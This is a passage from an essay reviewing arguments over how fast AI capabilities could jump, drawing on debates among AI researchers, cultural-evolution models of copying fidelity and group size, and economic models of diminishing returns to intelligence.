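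### Many small innovations

Before Christiano, the main gradualist was the economist Robin Hanson. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Hanson separated a mind's architecture, its general design, from its content, the particular knowledge and techniques it holds. He thinks most of what we have inherited, from the design of cells to the habits of industrial economies, is content that accumulated steadily, with an occasional change of architecture. He estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings of capability to go from unimportance to world domination in about a week, far more than the usual historical comparisons suggest. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of progress up to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI had nanotechnology.

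Hanson's 2011 summary of his side, *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributes human dominance to culture. Language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Hanson grants that culture has a threshold effect, with only minor benefits until it has enough support. He therefore accepts a threshold in sharing knowledge but sees no need for one in the design of minds. Sharing knowledge also helps explain why chimpanzees fell so far behind. Human latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains, but chimpanzees could not copy humans, or work alongside them, well enough to benefit.

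Much of Hanson's evidence comes from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he cites research showing that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and a record showing that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, was a jump, but he thinks it was no larger than one would expect from the previous seventy years of computing.

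This record covers what human minds invented and includes no case in which the minds themselves changed. Yudkowsky wanted to compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds instead. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that comparison. His question is fair because two cases are very few, but a large number of less similar cases doesn't settle the matter either.

Hanson's point about population bears more directly on human origins. He argues that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase the number of people they could support, but only made that number grow faster. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later version, in which the difference between humans and other primates at first allowed faster innovation without directly improving performance. Even a modest change in the growth rate can open an enormous gap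 over time. Knowledge that doubles every thousand years grows about a millionfold in twenty thousand years. If this is what happened, the Moon landing is evidence of long compounding rather than of a sudden gain in what each person could do.

Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains might change his mind. He read the literature as pointing to several modest improvements. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. His emphasis on content now looks more accurate, since much of language models' ability comes from enormous amounts of text and computing power.

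### Did evolution overlook something useful?

Christiano's reply requires that evolution missed something simple and that developers will not make a similar mistake. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts both in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He later explained that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce. He gave a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and cover a small part of what matters.

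Ngo thinks chimpanzees already have fairly good general cognitive and social skills, and mainly lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 40% probability to the explanation that advanced cultural skills are not very useful to animals whose other abilities fall short of ours. Work by Lewis and Laland suggests that if learners often make copying errors, skills soon stop being passed on. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups.

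Ngo gives 45% to the explanation that selection did not favour these skills directly. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. But chimpanzees and other animals help one another despite similar obstacles, perhaps because helping began among relatives. Ngo therefore finds it hard to see why useful culture did not start the same way. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that the skills are too complex for simpler minds to acquire. Human infants' sophisticated ability to learn language, for example, might depend on general abilities that had to evolve first.

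Only the 45% explanation supports Christiano. Under the other two explanations, which total 55%, culture becomes useful or attainable only after other abilities have developed far enough, so a breeder who had selected for culture from the start would have met the same delay.

Developers may have blind spots too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. An automatic training process sets the details of each modern AI system, and developers understand little of what it is doing. They may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with GPT-3, an early language model.

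A late discovery could have a larger effect than an early one. If ideas and computing power are complements, meaning each needs the other, an idea that arrives ten years late can be applied with far more hardware. If they are substitutes, growth in computing power keeps progress steadier when ideas arrive irregularly. Ngo's best guess was that in AI the two had moved from being substitutes towards being complements, though he was very uncertain.

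Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this missed the point. He took Christiano's claim to be about what evolution and developers select for, not how clever they are. Developers select for usefulness, whereas evolution did not select for early culture or intelligence. Shah would therefore expect continuous progress even from developers who were as poor at optimising as evolution. He compared the human jump to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's ability would leap in algebra but not in physics, yet it would be odd to call the late start on algebra an oversight.

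Ngo answered that culture did eventually increase reproductive success, so one could just as well describe evolution as optimizing for that success, but badly. Shah agreed that this description was not wrong, but thought it a poor guide to what developers will do. He asked whether a monkey born with slightly more capacity for culture would have more offspring. If not, selection would not have favored that capacity, however valuable culture became later.

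Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected that progress to be much smoother than human evolution was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt. Nobody can run the full experiment, but a shorter version would be informative. Breeders could select animals for how well they learn from others over some dozens of generations, and see whether their skills improved from the start or only after copying became very reliable. Shah answers the worry about careless developers well, but his reply is weaker against Ngo's 40% explanation, because selecting for usefulness brings no early gains if usefulness stays near zero until other abilities are in place.

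Yudkowsky made a related objection to Christiano in 2021. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also learn the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant. He concluded that some small changes to a brain must improve ability in many fields at once, regardless of what selection was rewarding, and that engineers could come across such a change too. He sees no reason why a system with 95% of the ingredients should have even a tenth of the effect. As an example, he pointed out that a year before Bitcoin appeared, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

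Christiano expected poor coding assistants to give way to slightly better ones, and expected these assistants to speed up programming a great deal before any dramatic change. This part of the disagreement can be tested by observing systems slightly behind the best, which should be worth slightly less on Christiano's view, while some should be worth almost nothing on Yudkowsky's.

### A bottleneck peculiar to evolution

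In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano by identifying the mechanism behind the human jump. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden increase in an AI's capabilities that some researchers expect. Pope argues that in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation, while humans also pass on part of their learning through culture.

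Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than genes do. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. These numbers are rough, and they treat one adjustment in a brain as equal to one step of evolution, though Pope thinks the brain's adjustments are probably better at storing information. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture is still about a hundred times faster.

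Pope argues that AI training discards no comparable amount of learning. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, not millions of small ones that they throw away. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), so even reusing their training perfectly would add little. Pope also notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. That is good evidence of smooth progress on the measures OpenAI predicted, but not in the models' economic value.

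Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time machines contribute more than people, or it could seek out new training data for itself. Pope expects neither to produce as large a relative jump as culture did. Both processes would differ from human evolution, so forecasters would have to study them directly.

His argument works better for training than for everyday use. Many copies of a model may each learn to do a difficult task and then lose what they learned when the session ends, much as animals die with their knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares list poor long-term memory and weak continuous learning among the deficits that, if fixed, might suddenly make a system much more capable. Developers could test this by letting copies pool what they learn and measuring how much later copies improve. An improvement of a few per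 cent would support Pope, while a hundredfold one would mean AI had a similar bottleneck.

Pope's explanation also leaves a threshold in human history. In his account, ancestral brains improved smoothly, but the improvement mattered little until culture could accumulate what those brains learned. Like Hanson, he places the critical change in how knowledge was passed on rather than in the individual mind. He does not explain why human ancestors became able to pass on enough knowledge while chimpanzees, which also learn from one another, did not.

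## The cultural view: the threshold lies in learning from others

Several researchers have spent much of their careers on the question that Pope leaves open, among them the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, the environmental scientist Peter Richerson, the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna and the biologist Kevin Laland. They think people are powerful because they inherit cumulative culture, which is knowledge that generations have improved until nobody could have invented it alone. In their view, any threshold would depend on how accurately people copy one another and how many people they can copy, rather than on how well one person reasons.

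Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, point to the range of places where humans live. The !Kung of the Kalahari know which plants they can eat in each season, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit need very different knowledge to live on the Arctic ice, and the Ache need different knowledge again in the forests of Paraguay. People in all three groups have the same kind of brain, and no individual could work out the local way of life alone.

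Many animals also learn from one another, but usually in a way that cannot accumulate improvements. A young monkey that follows its mother learns to eat the foods that grow where she goes, even if it never watches what she eats. Boyd and Richerson imagine early hominids who learn to make stone flakes in a similar way, each working it out alone because the group spends its time near the right stones. If one of them finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when that individual dies. Only animals that can learn a new action by watching it can build on one another's improvements. Cleverness does not seem to be enough for this. Capuchin monkeys use tools in the wild and live in groups, yet laboratory evidence suggested to Boyd and Richerson that the monkeys do not learn by observation.

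The view also fits the slow start of human technology. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of creatures with no cultural learning.

### How accurate copying has to be

In Ngo's example, a skill passes along a single line of learners, each with probability p of copying it correctly, and reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average. This average rises very steeply as p approaches 1, but it has no threshold. If p is below 1, a learner eventually fails to copy the skill and the line ends.

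A threshold appears when learners have more than one teacher. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, model a population in which each learner watches n randomly chosen adults and has a chance p of picking up a skill from each one who has it. If a share x of the adults has the skill, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

While the skill is rare, this is close to npx, so the number of people who have it multiplies by about np in each generation. Like k in a nuclear pile, np has a threshold at 1. The skill dies out below it and can persist above it. With one teacher, n is 1 and imperfect copying keeps np below 1, so the skill dies out. With two teachers, it can persist only if p exceeds 0.5.

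| Copying fidelity p | Average length of a single line (people) | Share who keep the skill with two teachers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 98.8% |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 99.7% |

The last column has a threshold and then saturates. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes the skill from extinction to more than half the population. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the length of a single line but adds less than one percentage point to that share.

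A skill that people copy badly rarely survives just because it is useful. Enquist and colleagues calculate that with one teacher and a fidelity (p) of 0.9, a skill would have to lengthen its holders' lives by more than 11% to survive at all, and they consider benefits that large extremely unlikely. Fidelity of 0.9 is also rare. Even birdsong, among the most accurate cultural traditions known in animals, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation, although young birds hear several tutors many times.

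Technology requires much more than the survival of one skill, because its skills build on each other. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that started with two simple skills and could invent up to eight more simple ones. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a simple skill, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one, with less useful skills more likely to disappear. When losses made up more than half of all events, groups sometimes had no culture left. When losses fell from 50% to 40%, the number, complexity and usefulness of skills all jumped. The loss rate by itself explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect.

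This threshold is partly arithmetic. Nearly every step adds a skill or removes one, so the number of skills grows only if gains outnumber losses. At a 40% loss rate, 5,000 steps bring about 3,000 gains and 2,000 losses, which leaves about 1,000 skills. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently, so the result is not only an artefact. But the simulation uses the loss rate to represent copying errors, and Lewis and Laland acknowledge that no data existed on the copying fidelity of different species. The model therefore shows that a small improvement in copying could have started cumulative culture, but not that human ancestors were near the critical level.

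Skills also vary in difficulty. A species that copies slightly better than its ancestors may cross the threshold for cracking nuts long before the one for building boats. If skills are spread evenly from easy to hard, a species' culture can grow gradually even though each skill has its own threshold. A sudden rise is more likely if many skills are about equally hard to copy, or if later skills depend on earlier ones. Some accumulation may need very little ability. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated travellers improve their routes over successive generations without sophisticated communication or thought, although this kind of improvement differs from human innovation.

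### Why evolution seldom produces good copiers

Few species can copy accurately, which is odd if the ability is so valuable. Boyd and Richerson explain that copying is useful only when others already know something worth copying. In their model, an animal discovers a useful skill alone with probability δ. In each generation, the environment changes with probability γ, making the old skill useless. A social learner observes one member of the previous generation and, if that animal lacks the skill, tries to discover it alone.

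When social learners are rare, nearly everyone they observe is an individual learner, and only a share δ of those has the skill. When social learners are common, the skill spreads over many generations until the environment changes. The benefit of being able to copy is then

benefit when common = benefit when rare / [γ + (1 − γ)δ].

Suppose that 2% of animals discover the skill alone and the environment changes once in a hundred generations. The divisor is then 0.0298, so the benefit of copying is about 34 times as large when copying is common as when it is rare. If the skill adds 1 to fitness and both ways of learning reduce fitness equally, the ability to copy adds about 0.02 when copying is rare and 0.65 when it is common. A brain that could copy but otherwise lowered fitness by 0.1 would never spread from a few individuals, though selection would preserve it if everyone already had it.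 The gap is much smaller for easy skills. If half of all animals discover the skill alone, the benefit of copying is only about twice as large when copying is common.

Boyd and Richerson call this gap an "adaptive valley". They find the same pattern in a second model, in which behaviour can improve over generations beyond anything an individual could learn. They conclude that observational learning probably began as a side effect of something else. One candidate is theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals, which may have evolved because it helped animals predict one another. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) makes the related suggestion that social learning is common but cumulative culture is rare because accurate copying evolves only under conditions that are stricter than those for other social learning or that seldom occur.

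The valley supplies a mechanism for Christiano's argument, because the first animals that can copy others gain almost nothing from copying. But the valley also helps his opponents, since a developer who judged each step by its immediate usefulness would get stuck there too.

The cultural brain hypothesis describes what might happen after a species crosses the valley. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a larger brain in itself lowers an animal's chance of survival, but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the animal survive or breed. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten animals that have small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy. Each animal learns alone or from its parent. Later it may learn more, alone or from the most knowledgeable members of the older generation. Then it may migrate, and it survives or dies depending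 on its brain size and what it knows. Brain size, the tendency to copy and the length of the learning period all evolve, and better-informed groups can support more members.

These changes can reinforce one another, because a larger stock of knowledge favours brains that can copy and store more of it, and those brains allow the stock to grow further. But Muthukrishna and colleagues find that this takeoff happens only under narrow conditions. Copying has to be accurate compared with what an animal can work out alone, learners need access to several teachers who know different amounts, and knowledge has to bring large benefits in their environment. Somebody also has to produce the first knowledge. A species that has come to depend on copying will evolve smaller brains if its copying becomes less accurate or it loses access to what others know. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason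 for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) used another simulation and also found that runaway growth was possible, and more likely when some traditions benefited the individual and others the group.

If the hypothesis is right, the growth of hominid brains is weaker evidence about reasoning than Yudkowsky supposed. He inferred that extra thinking kept bringing benefits as brains grew. But a growing stock of knowledge could have made brain tissue more valuable even while extra solitary reasoning was helping less and less, and we can't tell from fossil skulls which explanation is right. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* reports that most tests of the hypothesis compare species. Such comparisons can show that large brains and social learning go together, but it is harder to tell from them which came first.

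### The size of the group

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, adds the number of learners. Imagine N people who make bone tools and all try to copy the best toolmaker. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few people do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. A larger group will tend to contain a better best copy, which everyone then tries to imitate. In each generation, average skill changes by

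Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich assumes for copying errors. Skill improves only if the group is larger than

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. To maintain the skill, a group needs about 83 learners if the ratio is 5, about 616 if it is 7, and about 4,550 if it is 9. Each doubling of the group adds the same amount to Δz, so each additional learner adds less than the one before. There is still a threshold at N*, where Δz changes from negative to positive. A group slightly larger than N* gets a little better at the skill every generation, while a slightly smaller group gets a little worse until its members settle for something simpler.

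Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from soon after that. Henrich believes that Tasmanians also lost, or never developed, warm clothing and most fishing equipment.

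Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, left out children and older people, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and arrived at an N of 800 to 1,000. If N had fallen from 4,000 to 1,000, skills with an α/β between about 7.5 and 8.9 would have switched from improving to declining, while simpler skills would have kept improving, but more slowly. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools disappeared. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

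Some archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they were not worth making in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder, and that its people used bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. He also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting technology. Since the Tiwi outnumbered the Tasmanians, isolation probably matters more in these cases than population size.

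### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history. They maintain that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, shell necklaces and bark canoes, which are harder. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the canoes. This is a serious objection, although the two sides disagree even about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts.

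They also doubt that everyone copies the best. In simulations, the link between group size and skill disappears when people copy the most common behaviour or only their own parent, and many field studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated part of this criticism. If people copy the best toolmaker a fraction q of the time and their parents otherwise, Δz is multiplied by q. Change becomes slower, but N* stays the same unless q is zero, meaning that everyone copies only their parents. Muthukrishna and colleagues let the tendency to learn from other adults evolve in their own simulation, and they describe as "misplaced" the criticism that related models simply assume it. Neither reply addresses the point about copying the most common behaviour.

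Another objection is that Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, but a researcher could equally count a tool's parts or examine how they depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, note that many models link culture to population but define complexity very differently. Vaesen and colleagues say that when complexity is defined by the dependence between parts, population has an effect only in some conditions. They add that people who lose their best net-makers need not abandon nets, because they can practise more, trade more, or accept a smaller catch.

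Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported a role for population size, including Kline and Boyd's study of ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania, which found more complex toolkits in larger populations. The other six found no such effect, and in four of them only environmental risk, such as the danger of food shortages, correlated with toolkit complexity.

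The other supportive study came from one of the critics. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) analysed 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, by contrast, risk predicts toolkits better than population density does. Vaesen and colleagues suspect that specialisation explains the 2013 result. Farming societies often have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can master harder techniques than someone who has to do everything.

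Henrich's defenders can say that these tests measure the wrong population. N in his model is the number of people who learn from one another, including those in neighbouring groups, and a census of one group can miss most of them. The predicted effect is also logarithmic, so differences in climate could easily mask the effect of a twofold difference in population. Still, the theory has failed mainly in tests on foragers, the kind of people it was designed for.

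Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter sets the size of the group. In a typical study, participants in a chain make paper aeroplanes or baskets, or solve a puzzle, and pass on what they have learned. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this work, reports that culture accumulates more readily in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or use language. Participants can improve an object without understanding why the improvement works, as long as they copy the successful versions. These experiments show that group size can matter for modern humans working on small tasks, but they leave open how much it mattered over thousands of years in Tasmania.

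Even models that agree on the direction of the effect of population size differ on its shape. In Henrich's model, the returns to population are logarithmic. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, separate groups meet and combine their inventions, and small changes in population have disproportionately large effects. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* points out that models usually hold population fixed, although inventions such as farming change it. The case for a threshold in group size is therefore weaker than the case for a threshold in fidelity, because the fidelity case rests on simple arithmetic and does not depend on what happened in Tasmania.

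### What individual ability contributes

The cultural view places the threshold in learning from others rather than in solitary reasoning, but individual ability may still decide when a species crosses it. A learner's chance of copying a skill correctly presumably depends on memory, attention, language and understanding what the teacher is trying to do. Suppose that this chance rises in step with general intelligence and that each learner watches two adults. Hominids whose chance rises from 0.40 to 0.50 still keep no shared skills. If it rises again to 0.60, more than half of them keep each skill. Someone who compared individual intelligence with the power of the species would see a threshold in intelligence, even though both steps improved the individual mind by the same amount.

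In Henrich's equation, a larger group can make up for poor copying, but the necessary group becomes 2.7 times as large each time α/β rises by 1. If, hypothetically, the ratio were 20 for chimpanzees learning some skill, they would need about 270 million learners to improve it. Yudkowsky's remark that no number of chimpanzees could match a human would then be true in practice, but the reason would be that chimpanzees copy poorly.

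How closely the two thresholds are linked depends on whether good copying comes from general intelligence or from a more specialised ability. Boyd and Richerson's example of capuchins, which are clever but apparently do not copy, suggests a specialised ability. If so, a species could become much better at solving problems without gaining a technology, and the human jump would be little evidence about the returns to general intelligence. But if learners must understand a complicated skill to copy it, more intelligent learners should copy more accurately, and supporters of Yudkowsky and of Henrich could be describing the same event. The laboratory finding that people can improve objects they do not understand counts somewhat against this second possibility, although the participants already had human memory and language.

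The cultural threshold also gives limited reason to expect another jump above the human level. Once people copy a skill with a fidelity of 0.9 from two teachers, nearly everyone keeps it, and better copying adds almost nothing. Greater ability would still help with skills that are now too hard to pass on reliably. Whether that led to another steep rise would depend on how many such skills exist and how valuable they are.

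## The saturation view: intelligence runs short of other things to work with

On the saturation view, the returns to intelligence flatten much as the returns to accurate copying do, because past some point output depends on things that better thinking cannot supply. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei proposed asking similarly how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

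He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent machine. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light. And some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow exponentially.

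Chaos makes returns diminish very quickly. If errors in a forecast double every day, a machine that measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can predict only about ten days further ahead, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

### A fixed physical input

Kording and Marinescu (2025) use this idea to model the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*. They divide production into a physical part, which acts on the world, and an intelligence part, which guides the physical part so that less effort is wasted. The physical part might be an arm or an excavator's shovel. If an excavator is already perfectly guided, a cleverer driver cannot make it dig faster, because its engine limits its speed.

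Let P be the physical input and I the intelligence input. In a simple case of their model, output is

Y = 2PI/(P + I).

The two inputs are complements here, so output stays below a ceiling if only one of them grows. With P fixed at 1, a small increase in I raises output by 2/(1 + I)² per unit of I. The last column of the table shows output when the inputs can replace each other fairly easily, using a formula from the same family, Y = (½√P + ½√I)².

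| Intelligence I | Output, complements | Marginal return, complements | Output, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 30.25 |

With complements, output never reaches 2. Once I is 100, doubling it adds about 0.01, while doubling P adds 1.94. The marginal return to I is highest when I is lowest, which is the opposite of a threshold. With substitutes, marginal returns also fall, but never below 0.25, so output can grow without limit. Kording and Marinescu suggest that much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts comes from which of these cases each side assumes.

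Even with complements, the ceiling may be a long way off. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure from estimates for capital and labour in American factories. They also give the physical input a weight of only 20%. Their baseline formula is then

Y = (0.2P^(−2/3) + 0.8I^(−2/3))^(−3/2).

If both inputs start at 1, a tenfold increase in I raises output to 4.4, and the ceiling is 11.2. The 20% is illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. But an economy that grew elevenfold because of AI would hardly look like one in which intelligence had stopped mattering.

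As evidence for saturation, they point out that computers added at most one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though the cost of computation was halving about every two years. They also cite a late 2024 survey in which Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time. The average saving was 1.4% when non-users were included. These figures fit a threshold equally well if the chatbots of 2024 were still below it.

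Kording and Marinescu also point out that the number of researchers keeps rising while progress per researcher falls. This is evidence about the quantity of intelligence rather than its level, and the returns to the two could differ. Their model doesn't separate the two either, because it measures AI by effective computing power, which grows both when a company runs more copies of a system and when it builds a better one. They do cite some evidence about individuals, such as the slightly lower test scores of the very highest earners.

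### Machines that do part of the research

Jones's model of research separates the number of tasks a machine can do from how well it does them. The effect of better machines depends on the share of tasks they do, their productivity at those tasks, and how much the weakest tasks, or bottlenecks, hold back the whole.

Let C be the work a machine does per dollar divided by the work a person does per dollar on the same task. The laboratory uses the machine only if C is at least 1, which is the minimum productivity described earlier in another form. Suppose that machines can do half of all tasks, and that bottlenecks are as strong as Jones thinks typical. A laboratory with a fixed budget then works at

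1/(½ + ½/√C)²

times the pace it would reach with people alone.

| Machine's advantage C | Pace of research | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (not used) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 33% |
| 16 | 2.56 | 20% |
| 100 | 3.31 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 4.00 | 0% |

The last column also gives the returns to better machines. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and they become 1% more productive, it saves about a third of 1% of its budget and can do that much more research. Jones proves that, in the model generally, the percentage increase in the pace of research from a 1% improvement in machines equals their share of spending. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less on them and shifts money to the tasks that only people can do. The machines' share of spending therefore falls, and the next improvement speeds up research by less.

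The minimum productivity is a threshold, but research does not jump when the laboratory adopts a machine that reaches it, because at C = 1 the machine only matches a person's value for money. Returns are highest just above that point and decline from there. A developer whose machine is at 0.9 could truthfully report that years of progress had produced no benefit, but would be wrong to expect an explosion at 1.1.

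American figures suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, which corresponds to the row for C = 4. From there, infinitely productive machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast. Many of the non-labour inputs are telescopes, buildings and electricity, which AI can't replace. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour inputs, even infinite intelligence would speed up research by just 44%.

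In Jones's model, returns diminish as machines get better at the tasks they already do, but increase as machines take over more of the tasks that people now do. Starting again from the row for C = 4, the maximum speed-up with infinitely productive machines is 4 times if they take over a quarter of the remaining human tasks, 9 times for half, 36 times for three quarters and 225 times for nine tenths. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of these tasks. If they take over 80%, machines only need to be about ten times as productive as now to reach it.

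The outcome depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones takes his typical value for their strength from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated how the members of a team combine to produce results. The study found bottlenecks in every field, but its teams were made up of people, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also gives an example from his own work. Inverting one of the large matrices used in economic statistics would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up a single task brings limited benefits, but weaker evidence about machines that could also choose the question, find the data and write the paper.

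Jones expects the effects of very intelligent machines to vary greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software consist almost entirely of mental tasks, so these machines could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics need experiments, so the gains there could be modest. AI's recent success with famous mathematical problems therefore doesn't refute the saturation view, which implies that returns to intelligence would level off in fields that depend on experiments. Faster research would also face a second set of bottlenecks in the wider economy, where growth depends heavily on the sectors that improve most slowly.

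Modest gains would still add up. If productivity grows by 1.8% a year, it increases about 15-fold in 150 years, and at 2.6% it increases about 47-fold. A permanent speed-up of less than half would therefore make productivity in 2175 more than three times as high as it would otherwise be.

### Limits on what a mind can work out

Chollet's 2026 remarks are more about the mind itself than its surroundings. If intelligence is a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill, then it has a maximum. With the same information, a machine could do at most 1.25 times as well as people if they reach 80% of that maximum, but up to twenty times as well if they reach only 5%. Chollet accepts that individuals are still short of the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and a larger memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from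 external tools.

Nobody has measured this ratio for people, so the argument gives a reason to believe in a ceiling but doesn't show that we are near it. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of Chollet's argument is mostly wrong. A small remaining improvement could also be worth a great deal where one error ruins the whole product, as with a rocket.

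In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the world limits what intelligence can achieve. They imagine AI far more advanced than today's and do not claim that progress would stop there. But they think many important tasks have a high irreducible error, the error that remains however well someone reasons, because the outcome is partly random. They believe trained people are already close to this limit in many fields.

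Forecasting accuracy is limited by what can be known, however intelligent the forecaster is. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so unlimited intelligence would remove less than a twentieth of that error. Even such a small gain in accuracy could be very profitable, because people who bet at the wrong odds lose money on average to someone who knows the right ones.

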